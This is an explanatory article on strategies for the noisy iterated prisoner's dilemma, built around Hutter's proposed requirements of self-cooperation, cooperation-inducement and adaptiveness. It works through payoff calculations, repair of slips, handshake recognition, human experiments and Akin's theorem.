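# Three requirements for a good strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: cooperating with a copy, inducing cooperation, and adapting

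## The repeated game and the three properties proposed for playing it well

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Albert Tucker later added the name and the story of a prosecutor who separately tempts two accomplices to confess. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. This version is the main model for studying how cooperation can arise between self-interested parties.

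A strategy for the iterated game is a rule that determines what to do after any history of play. Researchers have proposed hundreds of strategies and still disagree about what makes one good. In *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hutter (2023) proposed three requirements for a good strategy: it should cooperate with a copy of itself, make cooperation its opponent's most profitable reply, and reply nearly optimally to simple opponents.

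### The payoffs

In a single round each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoffs, in the values that most of the literature uses, are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The first of two conditions that make this a standard prisoner's dilemma is the ordering T > R > P > S. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

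The second condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. Two players could then take turns exploiting each other, and each would average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points per round, less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. If T were 7, each would average 3.5 by taking turns, and mutual cooperation would no longer be the best a pair could do. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, studies both games that meet this condition and games that don't. When the condition holds, two players can never earn more than 6 points between them in a round, so R is the highest average both can get at once. R is therefore the benchmark in what follows.

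### Repetition with an unknown end

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, a defection in round 100 carries no later penalty, so both defect there. Their moves in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people behave this way only near the end. The usual remedy is to leave the end unknown. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the second computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose rules gave each move a 0.346% chance of being the last. Axelrod actually drew five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair, but the players did not know them.

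Suppose another round follows with probability w = 0.9, and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + 9 = 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns an expected 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. Alternating earns more than steady cooperation only when w is below 2/3.

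Most analyses compare average payoffs per round in the limit of a very long game. In that limit, the opening moves don't affect the average unless they change later play. For example, the constant defector's single payoff of 5 has no effect on its long-run average of 1. Hutter likewise states his requirements as payoffs "in the steady state", though his simulations ran for 400 rounds.

No strategy is best against every opponent in a long game. Axelrod (1984) proved this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* with two opponents. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect from the first move. But if the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, defecting on the first move earns 1 point a round from then on instead of 3. Nobody can choose the right first move without knowing which of the two they face. A designer therefore has to decide which kinds of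 opponent matter, and Hutter's list amounts to one such decision.

### Noise

In practice, players sometimes make moves they didn't intend. In the simplest model of this, which Hutter uses, each intended move becomes its opposite with a fixed probability p. Both players see the resulting moves, but neither can see whether the other's move was intended.

A single slip is enough to wreck cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. Here A means to cooperate in round 2 and defects by accident:

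| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both open with cooperation |
| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 | A slips |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | A copies B's C; B copies A's D |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | Each copies the other again |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 | And so on |

The alternation lasts until another slip occurs. If each player slips with probability p, a slip happens in about a fraction 2p of rounds, so at 1% noise the wait is about fifty rounds. The next slip restores mutual cooperation if the player about to defect cooperates by accident. If the player about to cooperate defects instead, both players then copy each other's defections and earn 1 each per round until another slip.

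Over a long game the four possible outcomes occur equally often, so the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose by tossing coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this result for any error rate above zero and below one half, so making errors rarer within that range does not raise the average. Rarer errors lengthen the spells of cooperation and the breakdowns in the same proportion.

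### Strategies as four numbers

Many well-known strategies look back only one round. Such a memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. CD therefore means "I cooperated and the other defected". Six of these strategies recur throughout the literature:

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | In words |
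|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always cooperate |
| AllD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the opponent's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | g | 1 | g | Copy, but forgive a defection with probability g |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate if both made the same move last round |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never cooperate again after a defection |

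Pavlov is also called win-stay lose-shift because the player repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0.

For generous tit-for-tat the choice of g matters. Too little forgiveness leaves the echo of each slip running, and too much invites exploitation. Molander worked out in 1985 how far generosity can go before stingier players start to profit from it. The formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* supplement reproduces, sets g to the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). At the standard payoffs these come to 1/3 and 1/2, so g = 1/3. (The main entry prints 25%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

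Grim's four-number code matches the verbal rule only as long as nobody makes a mistake. If Grim has begun defecting but accidentally cooperates when its opponent also cooperates, the result is CC and the code has it cooperate again, whereas a Grim player with a permanent memory would keep defecting.

If noise flips each intended move with probability p, a player who intends to cooperate with probability q actually cooperates with probability (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). At 5% noise, tit-for-tat's 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05. Play between two memory-one players is then a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, with the four outcomes of a round as its states. A player's average payoff is the sum of the payoffs for the four outcomes, each multiplied by the long-run share of rounds with that outcome.

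The codes leave out the opening move, though some works, such as *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, add it as a fifth number. Without noise, the opening can determine the players' long-run average payoffs. Two tit-for-tat players average 3 if they start from CC, 2.5 if they start from CD and 1 if they start from DD. With noise, the opening has no long-run effect, because Nowak points out that the long-run share of each outcome is well defined whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

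### The three properties

Hutter calls the requirements informal, but the first two can be stated fairly precisely. A strategy is *self-cooperating* if, against a clone, it earns an expected average of R − O(p) per round in the steady state. Here O(p) is a quantity no larger than some fixed multiple of p when p is small. This means one slip may cause only a limited number of defections.

AllC passes the standard because its loss against a copy shrinks along with the noise. The only defections are accidents, so the average payoff is 3 − p − p², or about 2.99 at 1% noise and 2.95 at 5%. Tit-for-tat fails because two copies average 2.25 at either level. However, the standard doesn't limit how large the loss can be as a multiple of the noise rate. A pair that needed fifty rounds to recover from each slip would pass, but at 5% noise, where a slip comes about every ten rounds, it would hardly ever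 be cooperating. It therefore makes sense to check the payoff at the expected noise level as well as the trend, and Hutter measures self-play at 5%.

A strategy could realistically face a clone of itself. Someone may deploy many instances of the same strategy, which then play each other, or other players may copy a strategy that seems to work.

The second property is being *cooperation-inducing*. A strategy has this property if it still earns R − O(p) per round in the steady state against an opponent who has worked out how it behaves and plays the reply that maximises the opponent's own payoff. AllC fails badly, since the best reply to it is to defect every time, which leaves AllC with almost nothing. Against tit-for-tat, the best reply in a long game is to cooperate. Hutter argues that a strategy without this property will do poorly as soon as some opponent can build a decent model of it.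 The opponent need not be brilliant, since a few dozen rounds are enough to notice that AllC never retaliates.

The third property requires the strategy itself to work out how to play against its opponent. A strategy is *adaptive* with respect to a set of opponents if it earns close to the best achievable payoff against every one of them. The term means little until someone specifies the set. Hutter is interested in sets that contain all "sufficiently simple" strategies, including at minimum every player who cooperates at a constant rate regardless of what happens. Such a player doesn't reward cooperation, so the best response is always to defect.

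A strategy that fails to adapt misses what Hutter calls "easy money". Without noise, tit-for-tat keeps cooperating with AllC and earns 3 points a round when it could earn 5 by defecting. Pavlov does badly against AllD. It cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move, so each mutual defection leads it to cooperate in the next round. It therefore cooperates every second round and averages 0.5 points, when always defecting would earn 1.

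Having one of the three properties does not guarantee having the others. AllC is self-cooperating but lacks the other two properties. Tit-for-tat induces cooperation, but it fails to sustain cooperation with a copy of itself and never exploits AllC. AllD is the best reply to every player that cooperates at a constant rate, but two copies of it earn only 1 each, and an opponent that studies it will defect too. In 2001, Neill proposed a similar list for a version of the game in which the players alternate moves, but the only simple opponents he considered were unconditional cooperators and defectors.

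### Why tournament rank is not enough

Since Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, researchers have usually judged a strategy by how it ranks against a field of others. Hutter does this too, but gives two main reasons for wanting more than a ranking.

There is strong evidence that a strategy's result in a tournament depends on which other strategies enter. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments with randomly chosen entrants and found none that did well in every type of tournament. The choice of entrants is not the only factor. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, traced tit-for-tat's success to the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the particular payoffs.

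The other reason is that a single tournament gives no one time to study the winning strategy and enter a new program built to beat it, although a program may adapt to its opponent during a match. Axelrod's second tournament came closer than most to allowing this, since its entrants knew the results of the first. According to Knight and colleagues, many of them designed programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate with programs like it. Hutter has this kind of reaction in mind. Once people know what works, they imitate it or tailor their play to it, so the next field of strategies differs from the last.

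Tournaments also give very little weight to how a strategy plays against its own copy. In a round robin of about sixty programs, each meets its copy once. A strategy that scored 1 instead of 3 in that match would lower its overall average by only about 0.03 points. If someone ran a thousand copies that dealt mostly with one another, the same flaw would lower their average by nearly two points a round.

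### A high payoff, not a higher one

All three requirements assume that a strategy's goal is to earn as much as possible for itself, regardless of whether the opponent earns more or less. People find it hard to keep to this goal. Axelrod had students play for several dozen moves and told them to collect points as if each were worth a dollar, without regard to the other player's total, but they compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one student defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and both did worse.

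Over 100 rounds without noise, AllD beats tit-for-tat by 104 points to 99. A player who cooperated with tit-for-tat would only tie, but both would score 300. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in such a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. Axelrod's test is whether someone else could have done better against the same opponent, and adaptiveness uses the same comparison.

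Glynatsi and colleagues seem to disagree when they advise players to be "a little envious". Part of the difference is that they judge success largely by rank. But they also suggest that successful programs may do well by cooperating with strong opponents and exploiting weak ones, which fits Hutter's aim quite well. Earning 5 points a round against a player who never retaliates raises a program's own payoff, and the opponent's low score is a by-product.

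However, seeking a high rank can be completely different from seeking a high payoff. In tournaments held in 2004 and 2005, some entrants submitted teams of programs in which the helpers always cooperated with the team's leader and always defected against everyone else. The leader rose in the ranking while its helpers gave up points. Relative payoff does matter in some settings. Hutter gives the example of a population where higher-scoring strategies spread and displace the others, so a strategy may have to outscore an invader to survive.

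## Testing whether a strategy cooperates with its own copy

A single entrant may submit many copies of a strategy. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe submitting a leader program to a 2004 tournament with 11,110 numbered clones. The organisers admitted one of the clones.

Copies also meet in evolving populations, even when a strategy is still rare. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) simulated populations made up entirely of AllD or of Grim. Neither population lasted long, although in theory no newcomer could invade either. Newcomers arrived in small groups, and the little they earned from meeting their own copies was enough to let them invade.

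### The calculation

For a memory-one strategy, the test is a short calculation that starts by adjusting the strategy's four cooperation probabilities for noise. When both players use the adjusted probabilities, these determine the chance of each outcome in the next round, given the outcome of the current one. After CC, both players use their CC probability. After CD, the first player uses its CD probability and the clone uses its DC probability, because the clone sees the round from the other side.

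At 5% noise Pavlov's probabilities of 1, 0, 0, 1 become 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, and two copies of it move between outcomes as follows:

| Last round | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| **CD** | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| **DC** | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| **DD** | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

The next step is to find the long-run share of rounds with each outcome, which are the shares that stay the same when the table is applied to them. For Pavlov, CD and DC each have a share of 0.0475, because each follows with that probability whatever happened in the previous round. The players therefore make different moves in 9.5% of rounds and the same move in 90.5%. The share of DD is 0.095 × 0.9025 + 0.905 × 0.0025 = 0.088, which leaves 0.817 for CC. The average payoff is 3 × 0.817 + 0 × 0.0475 + 5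 × 0.0475 + 1 × 0.088, or about 2.78.

The requirement is about how the loss changes with the noise, so that figure alone doesn't settle whether Pavlov passes. One check is to repeat the calculation at a lower noise level and divide the shortfall from 3 by p each time. If the ratio stays roughly constant, the loss is shrinking in proportion to the noise, but if it keeps growing as the noise falls, the strategy fails.

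The table below includes contrite tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that accepts retaliation for its own slips. It needs a chain of eight states instead of four because the players have to keep track of who is at fault.

| Pair of copies | Payoff at 1% noise | Payoff at 5% noise | Loss ÷ p at 1% | Loss ÷ p at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 2.99 | 2.95 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.90 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
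| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.86 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 2.78 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 75 | 15 |
| Grim | 1.04 | 1.19 | 196 | 36 |
| AllD | 1.03 | 1.15 | 197 | 37 |

The first four pass and the last three fail. Two copies of Grim cooperate forever without noise but do worse at 1% noise than at 5%. After any slip both defect, and they return to cooperation only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which is much less likely at 1% noise.

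Tit-for-tat and its generous versions fit a single formula. Each player responds only to the other's last move, so in the long run the two moves made in any one round are statistically independent. If each player defects in a fraction d of rounds, the average payoff is 3 − d − d², where

d = p / (g + 2p(1 − g)).

With no forgiveness (g = 0), the defection rate d is one half at every noise level, which gives tit-for-tat's payoff of 2.25. With any forgiveness, d approaches p/g as the noise p falls to zero, so d also falls to zero and even a tiny g passes the test. But a pair that forgives only 2% of defections earns 2.40 at 5% noise, hardly more than tit-for-tat.

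*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* requires efficiency, which means that two copies of a strategy must cooperate all the time in the limit as the error rate p approaches zero. For strategies with a fixed, finite memory, this is equivalent to Hutter's requirement, even though it sets no condition on how fast the copies approach full cooperation. The long-run payoff of such a strategy is a ratio of two polynomials in p, so if it approaches 3, its distance from 3 shrinks at least in proportion to p.

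### How each strategy repairs a slip

The ratios in the table are roughly the total points that a pair of copies loses per accidental defection. Suppose A and B are copies and A defects by accident. The pair earns 5 points in that round instead of 6, a loss of 1. The pair loses another point in any later round in which only one of them defects, and 4 points in any round of mutual defection. Accidental defections occur at a rate of about 2p per round and each player bears half the loss on average, so the loss per player is roughly p times the pair's loss per accidental defection.

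These are the moves after a slip if no further slip interrupts the repair, with A's move first:

| Strategy | Moves from the slip onwards | Cost to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | DC, CC | 1 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | DC, CD, DC, … until one forgives | 3 on average |
| Pavlov | DC, DD, CC | 5 |
| Omega tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, DC, CC | 5 |
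| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, … until another slip | No limit |

Pavlov restores cooperation quickly but loses points in a round of mutual defection. After A defects against B, B has earned 0 and switches to defection, while A has earned 5 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

Generous tit-for-tat restores cooperation by forgiving at random, without either player needing to know who defected first. Each player retaliates against a defection with probability 2/3, so one accidental defection leads to two more on average.

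Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of each player's *standing*, as Boerlijst and colleagues call it. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing can defect against one in bad standing without losing its good standing. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. If two copies, A and B, are playing and A defects by mistake, B retaliates once. A cooperates in that round and doesn't retaliate in turn, so both are then in good standing and cooperate again.

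This repair would be hard to shorten without leaving the strategy open to exploitation. *Five rules for friendly rivalry* reports a search of all deterministic strategies that look back three rounds, for those that cooperate with a copy, never let an opponent outscore them, and exploit AllC. About 4.3 trillion qualified. The most common way to recover from a slip, used by 21% of them, was also the shortest possible. The injured player retaliates once, and the player at fault accepts it. At least one retaliation is needed because otherwise an opponent could get ahead by pretending that its defections were accidents.

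*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov. It found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective against players that had adapted. A copy of a contrite player is always adapted to noise in this sense, so contrition is well suited to playing against a copy.

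However, contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. In Hutter's model they do, because both see the moves actually made. Boerlijst and colleagues also considered errors of perception, in which A cooperates but B believes that A defected. B then retaliates, believing this is justified. A sees an unprovoked defection, and the two take turns defecting as tit-for-tat players do, averaging 2.5 points until another error occurs. Pavlov recovers from a misperception as it does from a slip. Generous tit-for-tat also recovers, because it forgives both real and imagined defections. Contrite tit-for-tat's score of 2.90 is therefore unreliable if players can misread each other's moves.

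Two strategies that each cooperate with their own copies may still fail to cooperate with each other. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated that when Pavlov plays contrite tit-for-tat, both average about 2.33 points per round, even if errors are extremely rare. An error can start a repeating three-round cycle in which Pavlov defects without provocation and contrite tit-for-tat punishes it. The cycle continues until further errors end it. An approximate copy of a strategy therefore may not behave like an exact one.

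### Why Omega tit-for-tat fails, and what simulations add

Slany and Kienreich designed Omega tit-for-tat to break the alternation that ruins tit-for-tat. It plays tit-for-tat but keeps two counters. One of them, the deadlock counter, goes up whenever the opponent's move differs from its previous one and returns to zero when the opponent repeats a move. When this counter reaches 3, Omega cooperates twice. This rule produces the six-round sequence in the table above, so Omega appears to repair a slip about as well as Pavlov, but Hutter marks it as not self-cooperating.

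He doesn't explain the mark, but the published source code suggests a reason. The other counter measures how random the opponent seems. It rises by 1 when the opponent changes its move and by another 1 when the opponent's move differs from Omega's own. It falls by 1 when the opponent has cooperated twice in a row. Once it reaches 8, Omega defects for the rest of the game. Slany and Kienreich intended this to limit losses against players who move at random.

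A clone recovering from a slip raises this counter much as a random player does. In the code, a single slip by A raises B's counter by 7 and A's by 5 before the pair settles down. Each quiet round then subtracts 1. If B's counter starts at zero, a second slip by A ten rounds after the first pushes it past 8, and B always defects from then on.

At 5% noise, the counter has only about ten rounds to recover between slips. At 1% noise it has about fifty, and because it has no lower limit, in most games it would fall far below zero and do no harm. Omega therefore probably has trouble only with substantial noise, but Hutter's requirement explicitly covers that case.

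The deadlock counter also fails to detect constant mutual defection. If A slips twice in a row, both players end up defecting every round. Since neither changes its move, the counter never reaches 3, and they keep defecting until another slip.

Programs like Omega don't fit into a four-state chain, so simulation is the practical way to test them. Hutter had each strategy play 100 games of 1,000 rounds against a clone at 5% noise. Each game contains about a hundred slips, enough to expose a strategy that handles one slip well but breaks down after several. He plotted how the average payoff changed over the game and compared it with the payoffs for always cooperating, choosing at random and always defecting.

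Of the older strategies, Hutter classes Pavlov, generous tit-for-tat and contrite tit-for-tat as self-cooperating, but not tit-for-tat, Omega or DBS. DBS, a program by Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau, models its opponent and looks five moves ahead for the best response. It was the strongest older program in Hutter's noisy tournaments, but it can't cooperate reliably with itself. Each copy first meets a forgiving opponent, and the best response is to defect. Once both start defecting, each models the other as a defector, and the best response is then to keep defecting. Hutter's own first adaptive strategy falls into mutual defection in much the same way.

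### Handshakes

A program can also cooperate with its copy by recognising it through a handshake. The program opens with a fixed series of moves and, if the opponent makes the same ones, treats it as a copy. Hutter credits IP₀, which also models its opponent, with self-cooperation because it uses a noise-tolerant handshake. Such signals can also evolve without being designed, as Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*.

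Consider a program that opens with D, C, C and cooperates from then on if its opponent opened the same way. Without noise, two copies lose 2 points each in the first round and nothing after that, so their long-run average is unaffected. The opening mainly hurts the program in games with other players. Tit-for-tat responds with C, D, C, so the program earns 5 + 0 + 3 = 8 points instead of 9, and loses nothing more if it then keeps cooperating. Grim, in its permanent form, defects in every round after the opening defection, so the program gets at most 1 point a round instead of 3 for the rest of the game.

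Programs lose many more points if they treat every stranger as an enemy. Li, Duncan and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Strategies With a Master-Slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial-Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that always defect once the handshake fails. In a long game with tit-for-tat, such a program gives up 2 points a round, which may be worthwhile only if it mostly meets its own kind.

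Noise makes recognition unreliable. A three-move handshake succeeds only if all six moves come out as intended, which happens 73.5% of the time at 5% noise. If the pairs that fail then defect for good and the others always try to cooperate, the average payoff across pairs is about 2.47. The ratio test would not reveal this problem, because fewer pairs fail as noise falls, so the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion. But a single slip during the handshake still makes a pair defect for the rest of the game, which Hutter's requirement rules out. It therefore helps to check how payoffs vary between games as well as their average.

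Impostors are the other danger, because anyone who learns the opening moves can imitate them. A program that then cooperates unconditionally gives a defecting impostor 5 points a round. To guard against this in CosaNostra, a team in which helper programs let a leader exploit them, Slany and Kienreich had the programs repeat the handshake every 8 to 26 rounds, and each handshake encoded when the next was due. Each repetition earned the leader 5 to 9 fewer points than uninterrupted exploitation would have.

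Repeated checks protect against impostors but give noise more chances to make a real copy fail. In CosaNostra, one unexpected move ended recognition permanently. Slany and Kienreich suggest allowing a few mistakes before giving up on a partner, though this also lets an impostor make more mistakes. A simpler protection is to follow the handshake with a strategy that still retaliates, such as contrite tit-for-tat, so that an impostor gains little by passing it.

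Noise has not always prevented recognition. CosaNostra did quite well in the noisy league of the 2004 tournament, although its designers had not built it for noise. In the 2005 contest, where one move in ten went wrong, programs from teams of leaders and helpers took the first two places and a program outside those teams came third, according to Au and Nau in *Accident or Intention*.

### Leniency among human players

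Experiments with people also suggest that strict reciprocity works poorly under noise. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) found that noise reduced cooperation when a person's partner played tit-for-tat.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied which strategies people choose. They recruited 384 people to play in pairs at a Harvard laboratory. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main treatments a computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's. A player who cooperated paid a cost to give the partner a benefit 1.5 to 4 times as large, depending on the treatment.

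The researchers separated two kinds of tolerance. *Leniency* means not retaliating after a first defection, and *forgiveness* means returning to cooperation after having retaliated. When the benefit was four times the cost, people responded as follows:

| Share of moves reversed | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
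| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% |

Noise clearly made people more tolerant, but they were somewhat less tolerant at the higher error rate, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error.

Tolerant strategies also did well when the benefit of cooperation was high. From the players' choices, the researchers estimated how common each strategy was, then simulated what each would earn against that mix. With the highest benefit and one move in eight reversed, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, earned 29.7 points a game. Tit-for-tat earned 29.0, Grim 24.0 and AllD 21.0. Pavlov would have earned 25.4, but the researchers found no sign that anyone in the main treatments used it. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, AllD did best.

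This is only indirect evidence about self-play, because the payoffs come from games against a mixture of strategies. But when the benefit was highest, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 63% of players used lenient strategies, so lenient players often met others like themselves. The reason for their success also applies to games between copies. When two tit-for-two-tats players meet, neither retaliates after an isolated slip, so the slip lowers the pair's combined score by just one point, as it does with AllC.

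Tit-for-two-tats tolerates isolated defections, so a player who understands the strategy can exploit it. Without noise, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes it to retaliate. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that even with noise, in all their payoff settings, the alternating player would earn more against tit-for-two-tats than a copy of tit-for-two-tats would.

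## Testing whether an opponent who models the strategy does best by cooperating

Hutter's second requirement, that a strategy should induce cooperation, is meant to rule out weaknesses like that of tit-for-two-tats. To test for it, a designer has to find the reply that earns the most for an opponent who knows the strategy, then check that the strategy still earns R minus an amount proportional to the noise against that reply.

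### Finding the best reply

An opponent could base its moves on the whole history of the game, so there are infinitely many strategies to compare. The problem is much smaller against a memory-one strategy, because the opponent then faces a Markov decision process. The state is the outcome of the last round, and the action is to cooperate or defect. Together they determine the expected payoff and the probability of each next state. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) describes a learning player's problem in the same terms.

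If the strategy looks only at the last round, a longer memory doesn't help the opponent. Two histories that end with the same outcome leave the opponent with the same prospects, so it may as well make the same choice after both. William Press and Freeman Dyson published a version of this argument in 2012.

Randomising doesn't help the opponent either. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, proved that changing one of the reply's four probabilities while the other three stay fixed moves the opponent's payoff in only one direction. Each probability can therefore be set to 0 or 1, whichever is better, without lowering the payoff. Their proof covers strategies whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, as they do whenever there is noise. This leaves 2⁴ = 16 deterministic replies, since there are two possible moves after each of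 four outcomes.

Wang and Lin also point out that the opponent's payoff has no local maxima. An opponent that keeps making small improvements will therefore reach the best reply without modelling the strategy, so the test also matters for simple learners.

For each of the 16 replies, the calculation is the same as for self-play, with the reply in place of the copy. The best reply is the one that gives the opponent the highest payoff, and the test result is the strategy's own payoff against that reply. If several replies tie, the safest choice is the one that gives the strategy the lowest payoff.

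Some of the 16 replies lead to the same play in the long run. For example, an opponent that cooperates only after mutual cooperation will eventually meet a defection and play like AllD from then on. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, showed that 11 replies are enough to map every pair of average payoffs the two players can get. But this assumes that the opponent makes no errors in its own moves. In Hutter's model both players make errors, so it is better to check all 16.

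The same approach works for strategies with longer memories. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) gives the general rule that, against a strategy that looks back n rounds, at least one best reply is deterministic and also looks back n rounds. There are 65,536 deterministic strategies that look back two rounds, but standard software can find a best reply without listing them all.

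Wang and Lin did this for a randomised tit-for-two-tats, which cooperates with probability 0.1 after two defections in a row and 0.9 otherwise. The best reply is to alternate between cooperating and defecting. The opponent then earns 2.7 points on average when it cooperates and 4.6 when it defects, or 3.65 overall, while the strategy earns 1.65. (Wang and Lin print 2.67 for the opponent, which does not fit their description of the strategy.)

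The test assumes that the opponent knows which strategy it is facing. Wang and Lin give an example of a player who must use the same memory-one strategy against ten opponents of two kinds. The best deterministic choice, tit-for-tat, averages 1.90 points, but a randomised strategy averages 2.02.

### Akin's theorem

If there is no noise, two inequalities can replace the 16 comparisons. They come from Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, who calls the four numbers of a memory-one strategy a *plan*. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. (The subscripts distinguish them from the noise rate p.) Akin considers plans with p₁ = 1, which always continue mutual cooperation, and defines two standards for them:

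- A plan is of *Nash type* if no opponent can average more than R against it.
- A plan is *good* if, in addition, any opponent who averages R leaves the plan's user with R as well.

The definitions allow the opponent to use any plan, with any length of memory. The idea of a good strategy also extends beyond memory-one plans. In *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2017) applies it to strategies that Steven Smale proposed in 1980, which respond to the two players' average payoffs so far.

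Akin's theorem is that a plan with p₁ = 1 is good if and only if

p₃(T − R)/(R − S) < 1 − p₂ and p₄(T − R)/(R − P) < 1 − p₂.

If equality is allowed in the conditions, the plan is of Nash type. The theorem excludes the plan 1, 1, 0, 0, which repeats its own last move. At the standard payoffs, the conditions require 1 − p₂ to exceed both p₄ and two-thirds of p₃. The quantity 1 − p₂ is the chance of retaliating after being exploited, while p₃ and p₄ are the chances of returning to cooperation after a defection. So a plan that readily returns to cooperation must also be likely to retaliate when exploited.

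The proof starts from an identity that Akin takes from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. The average change in a player's probability of cooperating from one round to the next approaches zero as the game gets longer, because the changes add up to the difference between its probability in the first round and in the last, which can never exceed 1. Over a long game, the player therefore switches from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back.

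If p₁ = 1, the player switches to defection only after CD, and switches back only after DC or DD. Let x, y and z be the long-run shares of CD, DC and DD rounds. Then

(1 − p₂)x = p₃y + p₄z.

Now compare the opponent's payoff with the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. It gains 2 points in each CD round, when it exploits the player. It loses 3 in each DC round and 2 in each DD round. Its surplus over R is therefore 2x − 3y − 2z. Multiplying this by 1 − p₂ and using the identity to replace x gives

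(1 − p₂) × surplus = [2p₃ − 3(1 − p₂)]y + [2p₄ − 2(1 − p₂)]z.

The two brackets are negative exactly when Akin's two inequalities hold. The opponent's surplus then can't be positive, and it is zero only if y and z are both zero. By the identity, x is then zero too, so both players cooperate all the time and earn 3 each. If a bracket is zero, the opponent can spend rounds in the corresponding outcome without reducing its surplus, and if the bracket is positive, the opponent can gain from those rounds.

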